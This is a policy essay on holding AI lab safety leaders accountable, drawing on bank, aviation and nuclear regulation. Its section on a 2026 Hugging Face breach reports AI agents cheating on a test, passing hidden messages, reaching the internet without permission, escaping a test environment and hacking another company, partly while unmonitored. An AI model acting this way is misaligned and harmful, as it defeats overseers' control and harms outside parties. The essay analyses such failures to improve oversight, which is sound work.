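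Companies can also get around a dismissal rule by reorganising. A chief executive might let the officer keep her title but give her power of approval to a research director. A good rule would therefore treat the officer as removed if the company transfers her, abolishes her post, takes away its power to refuse approval, cuts her pay, or makes her report to someone whose projects she assesses.

Requiring board approval for such changes seems about right. A strict ban would be a mistake, because labs grow quickly and sometimes have good reasons to reorganise. Directors could approve a sensible merger of teams in an afternoon, once the chief executive had explained who could refuse a launch afterwards.

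### A dismissal for mishandling information

Suppose Maya is head of safety at a lab in California and has refused to approve a model that is due for release in ten days. On Monday, the security team discovers that she emailed a 12-page summary of the model's test results to an outside evaluator. Company rules require the legal department's permission before anyone shares results outside the company. Maya replies that the evaluator's contract already gave permission. The chief executive wants to dismiss her by Friday.

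No existing law sets out a full procedure for this case, but a lab could build one from the rules above. On Monday, management may suspend Maya's access to model weights and designs. She keeps her title and pay, and the company preserves her messages and the chief executive's messages about her and the launch. Her refusal also stays in force, so that management can't get a model released quickly by accusing the head of safety and having a stand-in reverse her decision. The non-executive directors could still overrule her in a real emergency, but they would have to record their reasons.

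By Wednesday, the company notifies its regulator and gives Maya the accusation in writing. The accusation must identify the document, the date, the rule and the harm the company thinks she caused. Nobody could prepare a defence against a charge as general as OpenAI's public explanation for the October 2026 dismissals, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

The non-executive directors then hire an investigator who doesn't otherwise work for the company's management. The investigator needs to see the email, the summary, the evaluator's contract and the records of similar cases over the past two years. Maya and her lawyer see everything the company is using against her, in a secure room if necessary. The company has little reason to keep the summary secret from her, since she sent it. The directors who will vote see the same file, and the regulator can ask for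 it. The chief executive can give evidence but doesn't vote.

The directors decide within 14 days of the discovery. German law gives an employer two weeks from learning the facts to dismiss someone for just cause, and that should be enough to investigate one email. The directors could extend the deadline once, by two weeks, for something more complicated. The company should have to show by clear and convincing evidence, the standard SB 53 sets in court, that it would have dismissed Maya even if she had approved the model.

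If the investigator finds that nine other employees sent similar summaries without permission, and that seven received a reminder and two a written warning, the directors should give Maya a warning at most and restore her access. But if she also sent the evaluator the model's design after the legal department told her not to, and then deleted the messages, they should dismiss her, even if the timing looks suspicious. Her successor would have to make a new decision about the model and explain in writing any departure from Maya's refusal.

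If Maya had sent the summary to California's attorney general, reasonably believing that it revealed a catastrophic danger, the company couldn't lawfully punish her for sending it. The investigator should therefore first check who received the summary.

If the directors dismiss Maya, the company should publish a short notice within four business days. It should give the date, a sentence describing the misconduct, the directors' vote and the name of the person who can now refuse a launch. It should also disclose that Maya was blocking a model when the case began, because the company would most like to omit that fact and outsiders would most want to know it. Maya could publish her own statement beside the notice, and the investigator, rather than the company's press office, would remove any technical secrets. If the directors clear her, the company should publish nothing unless the accusation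 has leaked. In that case, Maya should decide whether the company announces the result.

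## Deciding who answers for a safety failure

Maya's case concerns one person and one email, but when a model causes harm, dozens of people may have played a part, such as an engineer who ignored an odd log entry, a manager who shortened a test, or a chief executive who set the launch date. An inquiry has to establish which of them, if any, should have acted differently. Bank regulators do this routinely, and most of their method would work at an AI lab.

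### Five steps, in order

Suppose a lab releases a model, and a week later a researcher shows that it gives useful help to someone planning an attack on a water system. The lab's tests were supposed to catch this.

The investigators start by preserving evidence, because engineers will be hurrying to fix the problem and a fix can destroy it. They need the test results, chat messages, automatic alerts and a copy of the model as it was on the day of release. They also need every draft of the risk assessment, because a sentence that someone deleted from a draft can matter more than anything in the final version.

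Next, they establish what each person knew and when. Showing that "the company knew" isn't enough, because two evaluators may have seen the model give this kind of help in March, while the head of safety first heard about it from a journalist.

They then work out who was responsible for what, in practice as well as on paper. A head of safety might have a written right to delay launches, but everybody might treat that right as a formality.

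After that, they ask what a competent person would have done in the same post, with the same information, powers and time. If the head of safety had two days to read 400 pages of results, the fair comparison is with a competent person who also had two days. They may also ask why she accepted that deadline.

Finally, they separate the decision from the outcome. Suppose ten labs run identical checks and each releases a model with a one in ten chance of causing serious harm. We would expect about one of the models to cause it. The person who approved that model decided exactly as well as the other nine, and whether all ten decided badly depends on whether the risk was too high.

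The order of questions matters because investigators who start by asking who was in charge may settle on a culprit early and then read every email as evidence against that person.

### The UK duty of responsibility

Senior managers at British banks have had a legal duty of responsibility since May 2016, and the duty now covers other financial firms too. To punish a manager for breaching it, according to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), a regulator must prove three things:

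- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the firm broke it;
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

The government originally planned a "presumption of responsibility", under which managers would have had to show that they had acted reasonably. It dropped the plan in October 2015 and put the burden of proof on the regulator, as Mondaq's *Individual Accountability* describes. The original plan had some merit, since managers know what they did and the regulator has to reconstruct it. But proving that you took every reasonable step is hard even if you did, and managers would have spent much of their time collecting evidence for their defence.

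The burden would be heavier for an AI regulator. A bank examiner knows what a loan file should look like, but an official investigating a lab would depend on the lab's own logs and probably on its engineers to interpret them.

The FCA's *DEPP 6 Penalties*, part of the regulator's rulebook, defines "reasonable steps" as those a competent senior manager would have taken at that time, in that person's position, with that person's role and responsibilities, and in all the circumstances. It then lists 18 considerations. Several would suit a lab with little editing, such as whether the manager asked for an explanation of things they didn't understand, got an independent expert opinion where they needed one, delegated to someone capable and then checked the work, and dealt promptly with a problem once they knew or should have known of it.

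The FCA also considers how long the manager had been in the post and whether the previous holder handed it over properly. One respondent to its consultation wanted to drop the handover duty because many senior managers leave on bad terms, but the FCA kept it. Handovers would matter a lot at OpenAI, which has had three heads of preparedness since 2023. A new head can be expected to ask her predecessor which tests are weak, even though she can't fix them all in her first month.

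To decide who was in charge, the FCA starts with the statement of responsibilities, but it also looks at minutes, emails, telephone recordings and how the firm divided the work in practice. It won't discipline managers merely because something went wrong in their area. Findings against the firm also don't bind a manager who took no part in those proceedings. This protects a safety leader whose company quickly settles with a regulator and accepts that its safety work was poor, because she can still argue that it wasn't.

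The duty would transfer badly to AI labs in one respect, because a regulator can use it only if the firm has broken a rule, and few detailed rules cover how an AI lab must contain a model. A lab could cause a disaster through obvious carelessness without clearly breaking any of them.

### The computer migration at TSB

The PRA applied a similar standard to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer when the bank moved to a new computer platform in April 2018. It used a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The facts below come from the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023).

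TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted TSB to move to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, built it and was to run it, with the help of 85 outside suppliers. Abarca had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm. At TSB, he was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the relationship with SABIS.

The customers' data arrived safely over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, but online, mobile and telephone banking began to fail almost immediately, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

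The PRA paid close attention to what Abarca knew beforehand. In October 2017 he helped write a report on faults in the few services already running on the new platform. The same month, the chief risk officer warned the board in a report that TSB still couldn't see all the risks it was taking on through SABIS and its suppliers. But TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS was able to do the job.

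On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about being ready. It relied on statements it had requested only the day before from three of the four suppliers it considered critical. The fourth statement arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option. Nearly all these assurances came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. The PRA considered them partly statements of good intentions rather than of completed work.

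Abarca didn't ask for an updated version. On 17 April he assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation was reliable. TSB had stored SABIS's letter online with its other evidence of readiness, but the board's papers did not include it, and the directors relied on his assurance instead.

The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. Under that standard, he needed only to handle SABIS in one of the several ways a competent person might have. He could have asked for new confirmations once the tests were finished, checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' claims, or reassessed SABIS after the earlier faults.

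The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620, roughly five and a half weeks' pay, because he settled early. It chose 15% partly because of his seniority, the length and scale of the disruption, and the extent to which his failings had contributed to it. The PRA did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest, and it acknowledged his important part in postponing the migration in 2017, when TSB wasn't ready. TSB had paid the PRA £18.9 million.

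The case took five years, and because Abarca settled, no tribunal reviewed the PRA's reasoning. But a safety leader could easily repeat the failure. She will often have to sign a risk assessment that relies on someone else's assurance, perhaps from a contractor who says a test environment is sealed. The TSB case suggests she can rely on such an assurance, provided she has read the caveats and passed them on to whoever makes the final decision.

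### Wells Fargo's risk and audit executives

American authorities tried to impose much larger penalties after the sales scandal at Wells Fargo, but mostly failed in the cases executives contested. Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of the bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, took action against 11 former executives.

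Eight of them settled. The three who fought the charges had jobs that resemble a safety leader's, because they were supposed to find and report problems of this kind. Claudia Russ Anderson was the chief risk executive for the branch network and its related businesses. David Julian was the bank's chief auditor, and Paul McLinko was the audit director for Russ Anderson's part of the bank.

To impose the fines it wanted, the OCC had to show that misconduct was more likely than not. It argued that the executives had been reckless, meaning that they consciously disregarded a risk of substantial harm that was known to them or obvious. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, for which the PRA fined Abarca.

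The acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, ruled against all three in January 2025. His ruling followed a 38-day hearing before an administrative judge, who works within the government rather than in the ordinary courts.

| Executive | Hsu's main findings, January 2025 | Penalty then | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson | Did not challenge unreasonable sales goals; played down the misconduct; gave OCC examiners false or incomplete information | $10 million and an industry ban | No fine or ban; OCC set the decision aside in October 2025 |
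| Julian | Did not plan audits that would detect the misconduct; did not report it adequately; ignored risk events when recommending pay | $7 million | $100,000 in April 2025 |
| McLinko | Did not plan such audits or report the misconduct adequately; lost his independence from the business he audited | $1.5 million | $50,000 in April 2025 |

According to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Julian and McLinko argued that the OCC should judge them only by the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, which their experts said they had met. Hsu replied that those were baseline standards for auditors in any industry, and that the OCC's own handbook set out what it expected at a bank. An AI regulator would face the same argument in its first case, and it has neither a handbook nor a settled professional standard to apply.

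All three appealed to federal courts, and the OCC settled before any court ruled. In April, OCC (2025) announced the auditors' settlements, which also ordered them to refrain from such practices in future. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) with Russ Anderson replaced the January decision. She admitted nothing, and must show the order to any bank that wants to employ her. The order also provides that nobody should treat it as a ruling on the merits. The findings against her therefore cannot be cited as established, but no court cleared her either.

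In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, the OCC maintains that its cases were fully supported and points to more than $43 million in penalties from the executives as a group. Russ Anderson thinks the drop from $10 million to nothing "tells you everything you need to know". Christopher McNeil, the judge who heard the cases, speculated that the OCC no longer expected federal appeals courts to support it. The OCC's leadership had also changed with the new administration.

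Penalties seem to have depended heavily on who was willing to spend years in litigation. The eight who settled early paid about $43.2 million between them, while the three who fought paid $150,000. Seniority explains part of the difference, since the former chief executive, John Stumpf, paid $17.5 million. But the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, paid $1.25 million, and Russ Anderson, a less senior risk executive, paid no fine, although the bank took back millions of dollars of her pay.

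The bank's insurers paid the lawyers, whose bills for the three defences may have exceeded $100 million. Frontier labs could afford similar defences, so an AI regulator that wants its findings upheld would do better to bring a narrow case it can prove than a broad one with a very large penalty.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The best public account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives these dates.

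In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another and accessing the internet without OpenAI's permission. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service. The company then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

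By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. They were trying to cheat on a hard test by finding the answers elsewhere, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day, and said so publicly on 21 July.

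An inquiry into the people involved would have to look at six decisions.

| Decision | What OpenAI has said about who made it | What outsiders cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| To run the tests without the monitoring used elsewhere | Nothing | Whether anyone weighed the risk or simply overlooked it |
| To continue a training run in which agents increasingly broke the rules | Nothing | Whether the pattern was visible at the time |
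| How to respond to the signs in late May | "An internal team" saw them | Whether the team told anyone, and whom |
| How widely to investigate the crash in early July | The security team fixed it; "leaders" were responsible for the response | Whether they asked research staff what the agents had been doing |
| To resume the tests | Nothing | Who gave permission, and what they knew |
| To keep testing after Hugging Face's announcement | Nothing | Whether the announcement contained clues that pointed to OpenAI |

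OpenAI names no individuals. It has good reasons not to name junior engineers, but it could have named the executives responsible for testing and security without blaming either of them.

The events in May are the hardest to assess because the public accounts differ slightly. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the agents' message board or its significance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to the summary of the brief in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

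Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different failures. If the engineers saw something odd and misread it, they may have needed better training or tools. If they understood it and told nobody, the fault may be theirs. If they reported it and a manager did nothing, the fault is probably the manager's.

Staff may also have had no obvious person to tell. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. This suggests the old rules weren't clear enough. Under the British standard, senior managers are responsible for unclear reporting lines, so on this evidence responsibility for what happened in May would be more likely to fall on them than on the staff below them.

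Resuming the tests in July looks like the most important decision to examine. By then the security team knew that agents had overloaded a service and that some of its weaknesses needed fixing. A competent person would probably have asked what the agents had been doing and whether anyone had seen it before. Asking might have taken a day or two, and the company hasn't said why the tests couldn't wait. In defence of whoever decided, security teams routinely restart repaired systems, and few people had seen agents cooperate like this.

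The lack of monitoring also needs explaining. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning and flagged apparent misbehavior. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. The company had reduced its models' safeguards to find out how dangerous the models could be. That is a sensible reason to stop a model from refusing tasks, but a much weaker reason not to monitor it, because monitoring wouldn't make the test less accurate.

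OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Investigators should be careful with that claim, because during its own investigation the company improved a monitor's ability to spot the specific behaviour in this incident. They would want to know what the early July version would have caught.

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals helps a little in deciding who is responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found four cases in which its Claude models had got out of an outside contractor's test environment and into real organisations' systems. OpenAI's staff were evidently not alone in missing such failures, but an entire industry can be careless at once. Russ Anderson argued that Wells Fargo was no different from other banks, but even if she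 was right, that gave its customers little reassurance.

Independent investigators have examined only part of what happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July, and their 91-page report concentrates on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May, the opening of the security investigation on 5 July, and the last six days before OpenAI noticed. Most of what the public knows about the human decisions at OpenAI therefore comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is also based on OpenAI's report.

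An inquiry would already have some trouble gathering evidence. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt the crashed service, although it later recovered enough from other records to describe its contents. Heidecke and Scandinaro left their safety posts in July, and in October OpenAI dismissed two people who had worked on the METR investigation. OpenAI has given other explanations for these personnel changes, but investigators would need to hear from all four people, partly because it is easy to blame those who have left.

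It is also unclear what a British-style regulator could do with its conclusions. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify any legal requirement that it broke, and the duty of responsibility would apply to its managers only if the company had broken one.

### Hindsight

Once people know that something went badly, they tend to think it was predictable and somebody should have prevented it. In 1991, the anaesthetist Robert Caplan and two colleagues published an experiment in which 112 anaesthetists judged the care in a set of cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed the injury from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

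Britain's PRA says it considers the circumstances as they were at the time and does not intend to apply standards with the benefit of hindsight, according to Financial Institutions News. It no doubt means this, but good intentions may not be enough, since the anaesthetists in Caplan's study presumably meant to be fair too.

An AI inquiry could go further than a promise by giving outside experts the information that OpenAI's leaders had on 5 July, with the names and details changed, along with files from several other crashes that turned out to be harmless. If most of the experts would have resumed the tests, it would be hard to call the decision unreasonable. If most would have stopped to ask questions, that would be much stronger evidence against the decision than any investigator's opinion. This method would work better for less well-known incidents, because the experts might recognise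 this one.

Hindsight can also mislead in a leader's favour. A leader who ignored a clear warning but was lucky will usually face no inquiry. Regulators who want to judge decisions should therefore examine some near misses, where the evidence is just as good and nobody has been hurt.

### Many contributors

A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* discusses a later British case, in which the PRA fined a Mr Hunter. At various times he had done some or all of the work of a bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief finance officer, and the PRA assessed him separately in each role. The law firm concludes that when a bank's systems and controls are at fault, responsibility is unlikely to rest with one senior manager.

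That is a good reason not to look for a single culprit, but it doesn't justify holding nobody responsible. The FCA expects each manager who takes part in a collective decision to find out the relevant facts first and to contribute with reasonable skill. At TSB, other executives also signed assurances, and the risk and audit teams gave opinions. The PRA fined Abarca only for his own part, which was vouching for SABIS.

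Sometimes reasonable decisions add up to a terrible one. A training team rewards persistence, an evaluation team sets some problems that may be impossible, and an infrastructure team gives agents access to a shared service to install software. Each choice might be defensible, and nobody may have had the job of considering them together. In that case, the company should be penalized and no individual should be punished, except perhaps the executive who should have given somebody that job.

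### Scapegoats

Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct over five years, while the OCC pursued 11 executives. Many of the 5,300 had presumably done what the bank accused them of, but other people had set the sales goals. McNeil thought junior staff would find the final fines against the auditors "laughable".

Safety staff at an AI lab are at particular risk of becoming scapegoats because they write things down. The head of safety's name is on the risk assessment, but the executive who promised investors a June launch may not have signed anything.

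The reasonable steps standard gives a safety leader some protection because it takes account of her actual powers. If she could only advise, warned the chief executive clearly and was overruled, she did what her post allowed. If she could have refused to approve the release but approved it, she has more to explain. To apply the standard fairly, investigators need to start with the people who could have stopped the decision and work downwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record of who overrode a warning, which would make this much easier.

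### Silence, and what aviation does about it

If an honest mistake can end a career, people will hide their mistakes. They will call instead of writing, copy lawyers into routine emails, and avoid asking questions whose answers they might have to report. A lab might also run fewer tests for dangers, since it can't be blamed for dangers it never discovered. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the similar example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

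Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

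The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others can report a mistake or a near miss to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lesson. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't trust the FAA, which can punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for somebody who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, though it can still record the violation.

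The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or mistakes that show the person isn't competent to fly. People also can't use it if the FAA has found them in violation during the previous five years. European law similarly protects people who report their mistakes, unless they acted wilfully or showed a serious disregard for an obvious risk.

A similar system would suit the people who test AI models. A researcher who saw agents passing messages in May could have reported it to an outside body without worrying that she should have noticed sooner, and that body could have warned the security team and the other labs within days. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because a report about an unusual test might narrow its author down to three or four people.

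A senior manager shouldn't be able to use the reporting system to escape responsibility for a decision. If an executive ignored the researcher's report, her protection would not extend to him. Nor would the system protect someone for lying to a regulator, as the OCC accused Russ Anderson of doing. If a reporting system for AI labs excluded accidents, as aviation's does, the engineers who saw the first signs at OpenAI could have reported them safely in May, but nobody could have claimed protection in July for the breach itself.

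## Bans, fines and prosecution of individuals

Suppose an inquiry finds that a lab's head of safety hid a dangerous test result from the directors. The lab will probably dismiss her, but a rival that never hears the details could hire her within a month. A fine would punish her without preventing the rival from hiring her, while a ban would keep her out of similar work. Financial regulators often impose both.

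### How a British ban works

A prohibition order bars a person from some or all roles in an industry. In UK finance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can make one if someone appears not to be fit and proper to work in regulated business, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Carrimjee v FCA* (2016). The FCA uses the same criteria it applies to candidates for senior posts. The legal test doesn't require proof that anyone lost money.

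A prohibition order can cover a single function or every regulated function at every firm. Before banning anyone, the FCA considers whether a fine or public censure would be enough. Breaking an order is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a fine. Employers probably do more of the enforcing, because the section that creates the power (*Prohibition orders*) also requires firms to take reasonable care not to give a banned person a forbidden role.

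A committee separate from the FCA's investigators hears the person's side before deciding. The person can then go to the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears the whole case afresh and can consider evidence that didn't exist when the FCA decided. The FCA must prove disputed facts on the balance of probabilities. Under present law, the tribunal can reject a challenge to a ban or send the case back with findings that the FCA must follow, but it can't lift the ban itself.

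Either side can appeal further on a point of law, which takes time. In 2021 the FCA decided to ban Markos Markou, who ran a mortgage broker. The tribunal told it to reconsider, but the Court of Appeal held that the ban was correct and set a fine of £10,000. According to the FCA, the ban became final only in July 2025, after the Supreme Court refused to hear Markou's appeal.

British bans normally have no end date. A banned person can ask the regulator to change or cancel the order, but has to persuade it that the risk has gone. In *Jonathan Milroy Townrow*, a man whose request was refused complained to the tribunal of a "life time ban". The tribunal upheld a ban on a former trader, Arif Hussein, but called the result a "tragedy" for him. According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal dismiss challenge to prohibition in case of Arif Hussein*, it suggested that the FCA consider whether to say it would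 be willing to cancel the ban. A fixed term with a review at the end would be clearer for everyone, including employers.

### A ban for incompetence

Tariq Carrimjee was an investment adviser who was also his firm's compliance and money laundering reporting officer. In 2010 one of his clients planned to manipulate the closing price of two securities. The FCA concluded that Carrimjee had suspected the plan and chosen to ignore it. In 2013 it decided to ban him from all regulated work and fine him £89,004.

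The tribunal disagreed about his honesty, ruling in 2015 that the FCA hadn't proved he suspected anything, but that he should have noticed the risk and reported it. It kept the fine and told the FCA to reconsider the ban, adding that total bans for a single careless failure were "comparatively rare" in its experience. The FCA then barred him only from compliance oversight and money laundering reporting. He challenged this too and lost in 2016, six years after the events.

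The FCA accepted that Carrimjee wouldn't repeat the same mistake, but banned him because it thought he lacked the skills and judgement to cope with "novel and unfamiliar circumstances". That weakness would be worrying in a head of safety at a frontier lab, who meets novel circumstances most weeks, but it is very hard to infer from one failure. Compliance officers have seen price manipulation many times, so a tribunal can judge whether a competent one would have spotted it. If a safety leader misses a danger that nobody had seen before, her mistake is much weaker evidence of how she would handle the next one.

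### Jes Staley

The FCA's best-known ban is that of Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021. In 2019 he approved a letter from the bank to the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the letter, the two men didn't have a close relationship and had stopped contact well before Staley joined the bank.

The FCA later obtained hundreds of emails. In some, Staley described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and the two had been in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. In 2023, the FCA decided to ban Staley from senior posts and fine him £1.8 million.

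He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal (*James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority*, 2025). The tribunal found that he had acted recklessly and without integrity, that he had a clear motive to play down the friendship, and that some of his evidence lacked credibility, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). It cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had decided to withhold deferred shares that he might otherwise have received. He did not appeal.

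4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* notes that the case against Jes Staley, formerly of Barclays, was the first time the FCA had tried to ban a current or former chief executive of one of Britain's four biggest banks. Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025) says the ban covers senior management and other roles with significant influence at any regulated firm, so he could still take a more junior job. He was 68 when the tribunal upheld the ban and had left Barclays more than three years earlier, so it probably affected other chief executives more than it affected him.

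The tribunal decided this case by comparing a letter with some emails, which required no understanding of banking. An AI regulator could do the same if an executive signed a letter describing a model as thoroughly tested after receiving many emails from evaluators asking for more time.

The regulators had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a letter from a whistleblower, whom he had tried to identify, but they let him keep his job. A safety regulator might want to treat attempts to identify whistleblowers more strictly, since a lab's staff are often the only people who can report a danger.

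Dishonesty and recklessness are harder to prove when the documents are less clear. After a 20-day hearing, the tribunal ruled in 2023 that the FCA hadn't shown that three bankers at Julius Baer acted recklessly, according to The National Archives' *The Financial Conduct Authority v Thomas Seiler & Anor*. The law firm BCLP lists two older cases in which the tribunal overturned bans, on David Hobbs and Andrew Wilkins. Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) describes a case in which the tribunal upheld bans on two people from a pension advice firm but sharply reduced their fines.

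### Four other kinds of ban

American bank regulators must meet a stricter test by proving three things. The banker must have committed misconduct, such as breaking a law, engaging in an unsafe practice or breaching a duty to the bank. The misconduct must have harmed the bank, threatened its depositors or benefited the banker. Finally, the banker must have been dishonest or shown "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety, so one honest mistake isn't enough, however expensive.

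| Ban | What the authority must show | What the person may not do | Length and route back |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK prohibition order | The person isn't fit and proper | Some or all regulated financial work | Usually indefinite; can ask the regulator to cancel it |
| US bank removal and prohibition | Misconduct, a harmful effect or gain, and dishonesty or disregard for safety | Take any part in the affairs of an insured bank, or vote for its directors | Permanent unless regulators consent |
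| UK director disqualification | Conduct that makes the person unfit to manage a company | Be a director or help manage any company | Up to 15 years; a court can allow exceptions |
| US officer and director bar | Securities fraud, and unfitness | Be an officer or director of a company that reports to the SEC | A court decides; can be permanent |
| US nuclear exclusion order | Usually a deliberate violation or deliberately false information | Work in activities licensed by the NRC | Often one to five years |

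The American banking ban covers the widest range of roles. It forbids a person to participate "in any manner" in a bank's affairs, so a bank couldn't get around it by calling the person a consultant. A British order applies to particular functions, and a banned person can often find a related role that it doesn't cover.

British courts can disqualify company directors in any industry, and have done so for incompetence alone, most famously after Barings Bank collapsed in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had hidden losses of more than £800 million while reporting large profits from trades that were supposed to carry almost no risk. Three of the directors who should have supervised him fought disqualification. The High Court barred them for between four and six years because they had failed to ask how such safe trades could make so much money, though it didn't find them dishonest.

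A chief executive who approves a model without understanding the test results might deserve similar treatment. But the Barings directors missed something any experienced banker could have questioned. A court would struggle to identify an equally obvious failure in AI safety, except in cases of gross neglect, such as never reading the risk assessment.

### Davis-Besse

The most relevant bans for technical work came from a case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of certain reactors how they had checked for cracks around the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to avoid an early shutdown, and its answers made past inspections sound more thorough than they had been.

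The NRC let the plant run into February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling.

FirstEnergy paid $5.45 million to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case. In January 2006 the NRC barred David Geisen, the plant's former manager of design engineering, from nuclear work for five years, effective immediately. It had already given the same ban to Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer. Siemaszko said managers had denied him the time to finish cleaning the lid, and his supporters called him a scapegoat. Juries later convicted both men of making false statements, and both received probation.

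In 2009 an NRC licensing board set aside Geisen's ban by two votes to one, and the agency's commissioners upheld that decision the next year. The NRC's rule required proof that Geisen knew the statements were false. The jury could have convicted him for deliberately avoiding the truth, so its verdict didn't prove that he knew. He had already been out of the industry for more than three and a half years.

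The NRC banned the two men in the Davis-Besse case for allegedly misleading the agency about what the company had inspected, not for bad engineering. A similar rule for AI labs should also cover people who deliberately avoid learning the facts. Otherwise, an executive could protect himself by asking his staff not to send him evaluation results.

### How often bans rest on incompetence alone

Nobody appears to publish a count of bans by reason, but the legal tests suggest that few are for honest incompetence. American banking law practically excludes such bans, and the NRC's rule excludes them entirely because it covers only deliberate misconduct. They do exist in Britain, as Carrimjee shows, but the tribunal expects them to be narrow when the failure was a single lapse.

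Established regulators, which have decades of failures to learn from, mostly reserve bans for people who lied or plainly didn't care. When someone who seems competent makes a bad decision, they tend to impose a fine, as the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority did after TSB's computer migration. This practice is relevant to any proposal to ban people for poor judgement at AI labs.

### What exists for AI

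The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, all penalise the company. None of them lets a regulator bar a person from a frontier lab for a safety failure. SB 53, for example, forbids a developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an executive who wrote such a statement could move to another lab while the developer paid the fine.

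China comes closer with its 2021 law on personal information, which lets regulators fine the managers responsible for a serious breach up to one million yuan and bar them for a time from senior posts at related companies. In 2022 regulators fined the top two executives of the ride-hailing company Didi the maximum but didn't bar them. The law applies to Chinese AI labs, but it covers the misuse of personal data, so a lab that lost control of a model wouldn't necessarily break it.

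The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has no special power over AI labs but has occasionally banned individuals from a line of business. In 2021 it banned the company behind SpyFone, an app for secretly tracking people's phones, and its chief executive from the surveillance business, under a settlement he had agreed to. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, has pointed out that the agency's general rules could also apply to companies using AI, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. Such a ban would be harder to impose on OpenAI than on the maker of a phone-tracking app, because OpenAI could afford to fight the order for years.

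Under general company law, a British court could disqualify a director of Google DeepMind's UK company for sufficiently bad conduct, even if the company were solvent. But many safety leaders aren't directors, and no court seems to have disqualified anyone over the safety of an AI model.

In the United States, an executive of a listed company could face an officer and director bar for deceiving investors, perhaps by concealing that a flagship model failed its safety tests. That would apply at Google, Meta and SpaceX, and at Anthropic once it lists, but not at a private company like OpenAI. The bar is also meant to protect investors, who might accept a dangerous model if the company disclosed the danger.

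### Suing executives personally

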